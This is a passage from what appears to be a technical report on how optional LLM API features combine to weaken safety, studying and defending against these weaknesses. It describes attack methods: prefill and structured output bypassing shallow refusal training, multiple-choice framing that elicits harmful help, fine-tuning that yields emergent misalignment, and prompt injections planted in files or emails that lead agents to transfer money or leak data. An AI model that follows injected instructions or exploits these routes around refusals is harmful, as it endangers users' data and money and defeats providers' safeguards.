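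A provider therefore needs to list both its settings and the information it returns, since the combination involves both. The list should include information the provider never decided to offer. Ellis and colleagues, for example, used response time, which no API reference lists but any developer can measure.

While a fine-tuning job runs, the provider reports figures that show how well the private model fits the developer's examples, so that the developer can judge whether the training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could use the figures from Google's fine-tuning endpoint to write more effective prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) against Gemini models. The researchers told Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google replied that it had "constrained the API parameters that they were relying on",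 which limited what a developer could learn from the figures about any single example.

This finding is less clearly an interaction than the other two, because the attacker needs only one optional feature. But the people at risk may never have used fine-tuning. They could be customers of another company whose product runs on a Gemini model, just as Bob's call forwarding could defeat the screening on Alice's line. A provider that tested the fine-tuning endpoint only for its effect on the private model would have had no reason to consider these people.

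These leaks can also be hard to see in any single reply. Recovering ada's final layer took up to 20 million requests, each returning a few ordinary numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes something similar in attempts to copy the company's models. It gives an example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis and looks harmless, but whose purpose becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A tester who labels replies one at a time as safe or unsafe would find nothing wrong.

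### Trade secrets and harm to people

Losing a trade secret hurts the provider, but there is little sign that the 2024 case hurt anyone else. Carlini and colleagues write that there appear to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer. They suggest that the layer might help with other attacks on the same model, but they did not test this. OpenAI has cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping the details of GPT-4 private, on the view that a model is easier to attack when people know more about it. That is possible, but an attacker who learned a model's width would still seem to need much more for a usable attack.

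Finlayson and colleagues thought the leak did providers little harm and might do some good. A competitor who knew the width would still lack the training data, the human feedback and many other engineering choices. Customers could use the same information to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them. A company could also check whether a rival was selling a copy of its model, at least if the rival had not trained the copy further. They concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Their main concern was that some existing methods of copying a model would become cheaper, by a factor of about 25 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

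Copied reasoning is more serious because it can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude this way without permission. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning because it is especially valuable to anyone copying the model. A model trained on that reasoning can gain abilities it would otherwise lack, without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic worries that people could then use the copy for things Claude is meant to refuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development.

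In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said Moonshot had at one stage tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, which sounds right, since training on answers about coding doesn't teach a model what to refuse. But its February announcement includes no test of how readily the three companies' models answer dangerous requests, and no case of someone using one to cause harm. The companies could also add their own safeguards. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial reason to want to stop the copying, although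 this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

It's also unclear how much the thinking blocks help someone copy Claude. Anyone with an account can distil from Claude's visible answers, and most of what Anthropic described in February seems to have worked that way. The leak does harm only to the extent that the hidden reasoning makes a copy more capable. Carlini and colleagues in 2024 left open the similar question of whether stealing weights was any more dangerous than the copying that ordinary access already allows. The link between leaked reasoning and harm is plausible but indirect, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

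Leaked private information, such as a password or API key, can do damage the same day, without anyone training a model. Developers often share logs of their AI agent sessions, and they may remove secrets from the visible text first. They can't remove secrets from an encrypted thinking block, because they can't see what it contains. Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for tying thinking blocks to accounts. It also tells developers who delete a secret from a conversation to delete every thinking block that comes after the secret's first appearance.

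## Features that control the reply and the ways a model can refuse

Providers train their models to decline some requests, and a model normally declines by writing a sentence such as "I cannot help with that". It can do so only if the opening words of its reply are unrestricted, and prefill, logit bias and structured output can each restrict them.

With prefill, the developer writes the opening of the reply. Logit bias may change the odds of the tokens that usually start a refusal, and structured output can rule them out, since a plain-text apology is not valid JSON. All three features are working properly when this happens. The weak point is the assumption in safety training that the model chooses the first words of its reply.

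Most of the published evidence is of one feature failing alone, not of an interaction.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They studied two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Each comes in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat version with safety training.

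The researchers used 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The chat version of Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base versions were much less safe, with Llama's giving harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the researchers used prefill to start the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary writing, a sentence that starts with an apology usually goes on to decline something, and the base models had already learned that pattern.

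This gives safety training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose a model starts a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and finishes nine in ten of the replies it starts. The probability of a complete harmful reply is then 0.0009, which looks very safe. Training can reach that figure just by making the model less likely to start such replies, leaving it as likely to finish them. If the developer supplies the opening, the probability rises to 0.9 because the reply has already been started.

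To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, the researchers collected a harmful answer to each request. At every position in the answer, they compared the chat version's probabilities for the next token with the base version's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chat version's probability for token i and qᵢ is the base version's. D is zero if the two versions agree exactly. In the three-token example from the start, the bias of +2 on token C gives a D of about 0.39. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat version continued it much as the base version did.

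The researchers then supplied the opening of the harmful answer. The chat version of Llama had almost never given a harmful reply without this prefill, but with it did so 42% to 57% of the time, depending on how much of the answer they supplied. Prefill alone caused this failure, so it is not an interaction between features.

Random sampling can also lead a model away from its usual opening. Qi and colleagues report that varying the sampling settings raised the rate of harmful replies. This may partly explain why Larsen saw a model refuse a request in one run and answer the same request in the next.

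Ordinary safety training does little to move a model beyond the shortcut. People who write example replies don't naturally write ones that start to help with something harmful and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the provider scores the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the provider has few to correct.

### Training a model to recover

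As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose writing those unnatural examples on purpose. Each one contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and a refusal that breaks off the answer. The researchers made 256 of them and used them to train the chat version of Llama further. Half the time they left out the start of the harmful answer, so that the model also practised refusing straight away. They also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from changing in other ways.

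After this training, supplying a harmful opening worked only 3% to 5% of the time. The model's usefulness barely changed: judges in a standard comparison preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training helped less against automated searches for wording that gets past a refusal, which still succeeded about 18% to 19% of the time.

These results come from one small model, which the researchers trained on the examples after its developer had finished training it. The test resembled this extra training, since both used partly written harmful answers. The results show that a model can learn to stop partway through a reply, but not how well the method works on a much larger model.

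Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by changing how it generates the same first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama on an ordinary data set of summarised conversations, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of the reply, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma's rate hardly changed with either method. This failure also involves only one feature, and a provider that runs the fine-tuning endpoint could apply the penalty without developers having to do anything.

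### Newer models

Later research suggests that the problem persists but depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training examples in stages, using three models. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill better, which the paper attributes to this difference.

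A model can continue a harmful reply even when a simple program could recognise the reply as harmful from the model's internal activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the activations at that point. These activations separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies got longer. Activations at the last token of the reply gave a much weaker signal. A provider could run this check partway through a reply, regardless of who wrote the opening.

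It is hard to say how far the original finding applies to the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The comparison needs token probabilities from the model before and after safety training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the versions of their leading models from before that training.

Many newer models also reason before they reply, so the first token of the reply is not the first token the model writes. The model may have identified a request as harmful before it starts the reply. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot turn this reasoning off on Opus 5.5. Qi and colleagues studied models without this stage, so their percentages may not apply to models that have it.

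### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful answers

A developer can also limit a reply without controlling its first words. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, on subjects such as fraud, violence and invasion of privacy, and four harmful answers to each. They put every question to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to several kinds of multiple-choice question.

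A reply counted as a failure if it gave harmful help or argued for one of the harmful answers. A reply that gave only an answer's letter did not count. GPT-4o judged each reply three times with differently worded instructions, and three of the researchers settled any disagreements.

The table gives failure rates for six of the models on the English questions. The multiple-choice columns use the format with the highest average failure rate. For the last column, the researchers added a fifth answer that let the model refuse.

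| Model | Open question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The failures were often serious. Averaged over all the models, the share of English replies with concrete, usable help rose from 5.0% for open questions to 51.7% for multiple choice. The Chinese results were similar.

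However, Chen and colleagues did not use structured output or any other optional feature. They put the choice in the wording of the request, and the models could still write anything, including a refusal. This is therefore a failure of the base service, but it does show that a model may fail to refuse even when nothing prevents it from refusing.

The lack of an option to refuse also explains only part of the failures, and the harmful answers in the request evidently caused many of them. When the researchers removed the four answers but kept the rest of the request, GPT-4o's failure rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When they replaced the harmful answers with harmless ones, four models gave concrete harmful help at most 2% of the time, compared with 27% to 71% before. Even with the harmful answers in place, adding an option to refuse helped most models a great deal. The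 exception was Llama, which chose the new option only 2% of the time and refused in its own words in another third of cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 rarely failed on the human-written questions in the table, but they failed on 99.7% and 82.7% of Chinese multiple-choice questions written by GPT-5. When the same questions were put in open form, each model failed on 5.3%. The very high figures may overstate the danger, because Chen and colleagues warn that model-written questions may be less direct or closer to the boundary of what is harmful, and they did not measure how often the replies to these questions contained usable help. Still, a provider that tested only human-written questions would have been too confident.

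Having the model reason before it replied did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and off. In Chinese, it failed 86.7% of the time with reasoning and 96.0% without. In English, it failed roughly 98% of the time either way.

More training worked better in a small trial. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones. Its failure rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65% to zero, although a test this small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 5%. An earlier attempt that used only the harmful questions had taught the model to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well. With both kinds in the training data, it refused none of the 60 harmless test questions and answered more of them correctly than before.

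Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that when software forces a model's reply to be valid program code, this can weaken refusals even with no other feature in use. They also report that further safety training can restore refusals.

### A separate channel for refusals

When OpenAI launched structured output in August 2024, it dealt with part of this problem by adding a separate refusal field, which a program can check before it tries to read the record (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). In the terms of the formal test, OpenAI weakened one of the properties, so that the reply has to fit the schema only when the model doesn't refuse and nothing cuts the reply short.

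The announcement does not explain how a refusal gets past constrained decoding, so outsiders can't tell whether the model can still refuse after it has begun to fill in the fields. This matters because a refusal that is possible only at the start would depend on the same few tokens that Qi and colleagues found so important.

A model can also need a way to decline harmless requests. OpenAI warns that a model always tries to follow the schema, so it may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the fields. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a particular sentence in such cases. This is much like the fifth answer that Chen and colleagues added, but the developer has to remember to provide it.

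The Claude API has more than one kind of refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three:

- If a classifier stops the reply, the API gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping.
- If the input fails a check, the API returns an error.
- If the model itself declines, its refusal arrives as ordinary text.

The company's guide to structured output tells developers to expect the first of these signals whenever Claude declines for safety reasons. The two pages are not fully consistent. A refusal in ordinary text would break the schema without sending the signal the program checks for, and neither page covers whether this can happen.

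A classifier is a separate program from the model, so it can stop a reply even if the schema leaves no room for a refusal or the caller wrote the reply's opening words. It still has to recognise the content as harmful, which may be harder in an unusual format.

Developers who count only errors can easily miss these refusals, because the API reports them as successful responses. In a batch job, which processes many requests together, a refused request has the status "succeeded". Anthropic therefore advises developers to track refusals separately.

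Sometimes the schema leads to a refusal. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI suggested adding a field for the model's reasoning, since writing out the steps can improve the final answer. On Claude, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may now cause the API to decline the request as an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The same safeguard applies to requests without a schema, so it is a rule of the base service rather than an interaction between features.

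### Combinations that the APIs reject

Providers can also stop two features from meeting at all. The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI gives several examples.

| Provider | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Structured output with citations | The API returns an error |
| Anthropic | Structured output with prefill | Anthropic lists the two as incompatible |
| Anthropic | Extended thinking with prefill, before Claude 4.6 | Anthropic did not support it |
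| OpenAI | Structured output with a fine-tuned model | The API returns an error if the schema uses certain limits, such as a minimum text length |
| OpenAI | Structured output with parallel tool calls (2024) | The request goes ahead, but the calls may not fit the schema |

Citations show why such rules exist. They link statements in the reply to passages in the developer's documents, and Claude has to place them between pieces of text, where a strict JSON schema leaves no room for them. Each feature works alone but the two cannot work together, so this is a true interaction, like that between call waiting and call forwarding on a busy line. Combining them would produce a malformed reply rather than a harmful one. The developer learns of the conflict immediately from the error, whereas a developer who overlooks OpenAI's note on parallel calls may discover that conflict only when a program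 fails.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* describes prefill as incompatible with extended thinking, an earlier setting that made Claude reason before replying. Developers who wanted that reasoning therefore could not use prefill even before Anthropic withdrew it altogether.

With forced tool calls, the API rejects the setting itself. Anthropic stopped accepting them on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and Opus 5.5 does not accept them either. The model must be free to reply in text instead of calling a tool, but developers can still require any call it makes to follow a schema.

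### How Anthropic ended prefill

Anthropic withdrew prefill in 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Prefilled requests that worked on Sonnet 4.5 returned an error on these models. The restriction also applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Fable 5.1 tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead, and its entry on prefill gives no reason.

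Developers who had used prefill to get JSON could already use structured outputs instead, which are more reliable because they enforce the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta of the feature on 14 November 2025, and it became generally available on 4 February 2026. Prefill had no equally direct replacement for keeping a character in role, so developers now have to rely on instructions for that.

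The change also affected people who may never have chosen to use prefill. In a forum post, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with both 4.6 models ran normally for a while and then failed with the prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had left one of Claude's messages at the end of the conversation, which the API would treat as the start of a new reply.

Qi and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's reply in their test. Whatever Anthropic's reason, developers can no longer do that on these models. Ending prefill removes one way to exploit shallow safety training but does not make the training deeper. The restriction also depends on the model. Anthropic's guide to structured output still lists prefill as an incompatible feature, presumably because some older Claude models accept it.

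## Fine-tuned models and tools in combination with other features

Prefill, logit bias and structured output all act on a model that the provider has already tested, but fine-tuning replaces that model with a new one for the developer's requests. A test of the original model with prefill doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model meets the same safety requirement, with or without prefill. The provider can't run the missing tests in advance because each developer trains on different data.

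As Qi and colleagues found with their summaries, even harmless data can make a model less safe. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) saw the same in five of six small open models after fine-tuning them on a public collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of toxic replies from Google's Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. A safety figure for the original model may therefore not hold after even ordinary fine-tuning.

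### The 2023 tests of GPT-4

In late 2023 OpenAI was adding features to the API for GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) examined three of them: fine-tuning, function calling (OpenAI's name for tool calling) and knowledge retrieval, which lets the model search files that a developer has uploaded.

OpenAI's filter rejected the researchers' harmful training sets for GPT-4 but accepted the harmless ones. The researchers then sent each private model 520 harmful requests, worded so that ordinary GPT-4 still refused almost all of them and gave fully harmful replies to only 0.8%. One private model trained on harmless examples gave fully harmful replies to 71.2% of the requests, while another, trained on a different harmless set, did so for 1.3%. This difference would not have been obvious beforehand from the two training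 sets.

A third private model gave harmful replies to 80.8% of the specially worded requests but only 3.5% of the plain ones, so a tester who used plain requests would have thought it nearly safe. This is the same pattern as a feature interaction, though it isn't strictly one because wording is not an optional feature. The special wording had little effect on ordinary GPT-4, and the training had little effect when requests were plain, but together they removed most refusals.

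To test function calling, Pelrine and colleagues built an assistant for an imaginary food delivery company. The assistant passed any user input to the company's functions without checking it. To test retrieval, they uploaded a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant followed them when a user asked for a summary. In one case it described a neutral article negatively.

Only one of these tests combined two of the features, retrieval and function calling. A planted file contained an instruction to call a function that transferred money, and the assistant called it when the user asked for a summary of the file. The attack needed both features, because whoever wrote the file could only have made the summary misleading if the assistant couldn't call functions, and the assistant wouldn't have had the file without retrieval. Each feature on its own therefore meets the requirement that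 strangers can't spend the user's money, but the combination doesn't. The test was a demonstration with an invented function, and the researchers did not report how often the attack would work.

Researchers found that GPT-4 did not give more weight to text from functions and files than to the user's own messages. Such a preference might have weakened its refusals. They recommended repeating the test on later models, because training a model to use functions and files could introduce the preference.

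Discussions of API safety often start with this study, and its results support its conclusion that providers should test new API features even when the underlying model stays the same. It provides much less evidence about combinations of features, because it did not test fine-tuned models with functions to call or files to search. All of its results also come from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

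### Insecure code and the form of the answer

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence that fine-tuning interacts with something else. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts, none of which appeared in the training examples. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

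On eight questions, the private model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same people, reports that the rate rose to 65% when the form of the questions resembled the coding examples. The 20% figure is probably high, because the original team chose those eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting results, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

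In that experiment, fine-tuning alone already causes the failure, and the format makes it worse. The follow-up by Dubiński and colleagues separates the two effects more clearly. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They asked the private models each of the eight questions 100 times in free text, and 100 times with a standing instruction to write the answer as text inside a piece of Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs.

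| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, free text | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, free text | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in the code-like format, and the fine-tuned model looked almost harmless in free text. When the fine-tuned model answered in the code-like format, about a quarter of its answers were misaligned. This is a harmful interaction, the first row of the diagnosis table, or very close to it.

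In Dubiński and colleagues' explanation, a model can get better at predicting its training examples either by changing how it behaves everywhere or by learning to behave differently when it sees certain cues. In the mixed data, the bad examples all look like code and the good ones all look like conversation, so the model has an easy cue to use. Oddly, the behavior this cue triggers is not limited to code. When asked about gender roles or a troubled marriage in the code-like format, the model can still give the kind of answer that the original experiment found.

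The researchers asked for the format in words and did not use constrained decoding. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning interacts with the form of a reply, but not whether the structured output feature has the same effect. This matters because developers often fine-tune with a format in mind. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* suggests training a model to produce better JSON or function calls, and the fine-tuning examples for a private model trained that way will all share one distinctive form.

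Dubiński and colleagues further trained GPT-4o models, previously fine-tuned only on insecure code, on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared in free text. In the code-like format they fell to 0.41%, about ten times the free-text rate, and the remaining ones came from two of the eight questions.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained something poisonous. When poisonous fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o answered the usual questions normally. When the researchers set the same questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry, some answers were misaligned, up to 8.7% for one question. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that a tester who hasn't seen the training data is unlikely to guess the cue. A provider that runs a fine-tuning endpoint has a better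 chance of finding it than most testers, because the developer has to upload the data.

OpenAI had switched off its fine-tuning safety filters for these experiments as part of a programme for researchers. The results measure how the training changes a model, but OpenAI might not have allowed an ordinary customer to use the fine-tuned model.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted the effect only if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse on 240 prompts. Two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), and the two that showed the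 effect in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights.

The effect also came late in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the task before their other answers got worse, so stopping early would avoid most of the damage. The researchers couldn't stop GPT-4o's training partway, but training it more slowly removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

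Fine-tuning on bad medical advice was harder to deal with. It produced misalignment in all 12 models, and so early that stopping training in time to avoid it would have meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance. This is partly because the test includes questions about harm and safety, which are directly related to bad medical advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein's prompts are unfinished sentences with no code-like format. Given the results of Dubiński and colleagues, a clean score on such prompts is weaker evidence than it appears. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts on two of the models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B did about as badly as it would have without early stopping.

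*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside those subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers changed the format of the training prompts but kept the content the same. Misalignment fell in every model and data set they tried, by 52.5% on average. So prompt format matters during training as well as when a developer uses the model.

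These percentages are not all comparable with each other. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 training sets, and they warn that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Some tests also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Models with similar overall rates could behave badly in different ways. The comparison between free text and the code-like format is more reliable than most because both sides used the same questions, private models and scoring method.

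### Checking the data and checking the model

Microsoft checks a developer's training data and stops the training job if it finds too much harmful content. It then tests the trained model before the developer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many examples in any category fail.

OpenAI does not state whether it runs these tests with a schema or tools enabled, or in the format of the developer's own examples. If it tests only in ordinary conversation, a model like the ones Dubiński and colleagues trained could pass. OpenAI also runs the tests only once, when the fine-tuning job finishes, but a private model can stay in service for years while the provider adds features to the API.

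Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried a more thorough check. They gave an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, the training data, the original model and the private model, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight harmful private models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The researchers chose harmful models whose training data would pass an ordinary filter because each example looked innocent by itself. One was trained on Betley and colleagues' insecure code.

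The table shows how many of the harmful models the agent caught with different tools, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test with 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| The data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
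| All of the above, with the adapted test, plus summaries of the whole data set and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Many of the harmful models misbehaved only under particular conditions, which a standard test doesn't reproduce. Reading the training data alone often wasn't enough to identify a harmful model either. The agent did best when it could read the data, work out which conditions might matter, and test the model under them. The same approach should suit the insecure-code models, where the cue is obvious from the examples. It would also be a sensible way to decide which other features to switch on during a test.

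The false-alarm rate is very rough because it comes from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. At a 1% rate, that is a single false alarm, and one alarm more or less can move the threshold a long way. This may be why one set of tools detected 4.2% of the harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate and 59.5% at 5%. Some of the alarms also had a basis, since a model trained on Kashmiri text, which the researchers had classed as harmless, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

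Even a true false-positive rate of 1% would be a burden for a large provider. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training jobs are harmful. The agent would catch about 11 of them and miss the other nine. It would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so a reviewer would have to check roughly ten flagged jobs to find each harmful one. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still evade the agent frequently. Running ten audits and having another agent review them did better in a simpler set-up, detecting 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, though it costs correspondingly more.

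*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a way to detect harmful content during use when private models have learned to read and write it in a disguised form. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. It was 96.8% to 100% accurate on disguised harmful content, including disguises absent from its training data, and at least 99.6% accurate on the tests of ordinary private models. OpenAI's standard moderation filter caught almost none of the disguised content, since the text looks innocent. A separate strong model, which the researchers had warned about disguises, was 45.8% to 100% accurate, depending on the disguise.

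A check of this kind runs on each request as it arrives, so the provider doesn't have to predict which features the developer will combine. But the researchers did not test it with other API features, or against attackers who knew about it and adapted.

### From answers to actions

Safety tests can also miss part of what a model does when it uses tools. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests of agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions over many steps. The training was done by the developer, not by a customer through fine-tuning, but a provider that tested refusals only in conversation would still have reported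 that it worked.

Tools can cause harm even when the model isn't misaligned. The company that received John Smith's email might replace its simple extraction program with an agent that reads incoming mail, looks customers up in the database and sends replies. Anyone who emails the company can then put text in front of the agent. If a message contains instructions, the agent may follow them, as GPT-4 did with the planted file in 2023. It could look up other customers and send their details to the sender.

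In a June 2025 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison used the term "the lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He advises against putting all three in one agent, because nobody has a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads.

Strangers must not be able to obtain private data through the agent. The table shows whether this requirement holds when the agent has two of the three parts and when it has all three.

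| Private data | Untrusted content | A way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A stranger can give instructions, but the data has nowhere to go |
| Yes | No | Yes | The data could leave, but no stranger can tell the agent to send it |
| No | Yes | Yes | A stranger can make the agent send something, but it has no secrets |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger can obtain the data |

If a provider tested these abilities two at a time, every pair would meet the requirement. The leak is a three-way interaction, like the one that put Alice's withheld number on Bob's itemised bill, so only a test that combines all three abilities would reveal it.

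One tool can supply more than one of the three parts, so counting tools is not a safe way to count the parts. An email tool can supply all three: private messages, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A web tool can supply two, because it brings in pages that strangers wrote and can carry information out in its requests to websites. If the provider offers the web tool and a developer adds a tool for a customer database, that seemingly small addition gives the agent all three parts. The provider may know little about the database, and the developer may not think of a search tool as a way to send information out.

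Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft's 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked about something related, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files, follow the instructions, and write a reply that caused private information to leave the company, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's safeguards at several points along this path, including a classifier for planted instructions. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers in 2025. It said that no customers had been affected.

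Copilot was supposed to search the employee's mail, read internal documents and display rich replies, and all three features worked. The leak required the outsider's email, the internal files and a way to send the data out, so removing any one of them would have prevented it.

Meta turned the idea into a rule for its own engineers and other developers in *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. The limit applies to a session because text stays in the model's context. For example, an agent that reads a stranger's web page in the morning and opens a customer file that afternoon in the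 same session has combined the first two properties.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's, since it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that it treats the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as acceptable. The money transfer that Pelrine and colleagues demonstrated needed only those two, so an agent can follow the rule of two and leak no secrets but still let a stranger spend its owner's money. The number of features that must combine to cause a failure depends on the safety requirement, so a provider can't pick one number in advance and test only combinations up to that size.

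Neither rule comes from a controlled trial, and nobody seems to have measured how many leaks they prevent. They are also inconvenient, because the sales agent is useful only if it can read strangers' emails, has access to customer information and can write back. Without any one of these, a member of staff would have to do that part of the work.

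## Listing assumptions and choosing which combinations to examine

Willison's three-part rule is easy to check because it specifies the dangerous parts in advance. To find combinations nobody has identified yet, a provider has to start by listing what must be true for each of its own features to be safe.

The API's reference pages are not enough for listing assumptions, because they give only each setting's name, type and permitted range. Calder and colleagues warn that even a standardised description of that kind does not prevent interactions, because it leaves out how the software on each side interprets the values exchanged. Blair, Blair and colleagues (2001), in *'Feature' Interactions Outside a Telecom Domain*, make a similar complaint that engineers who build software from components typically check that the types match where two components connect, which misses subtler clashes.

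### What to record about each feature

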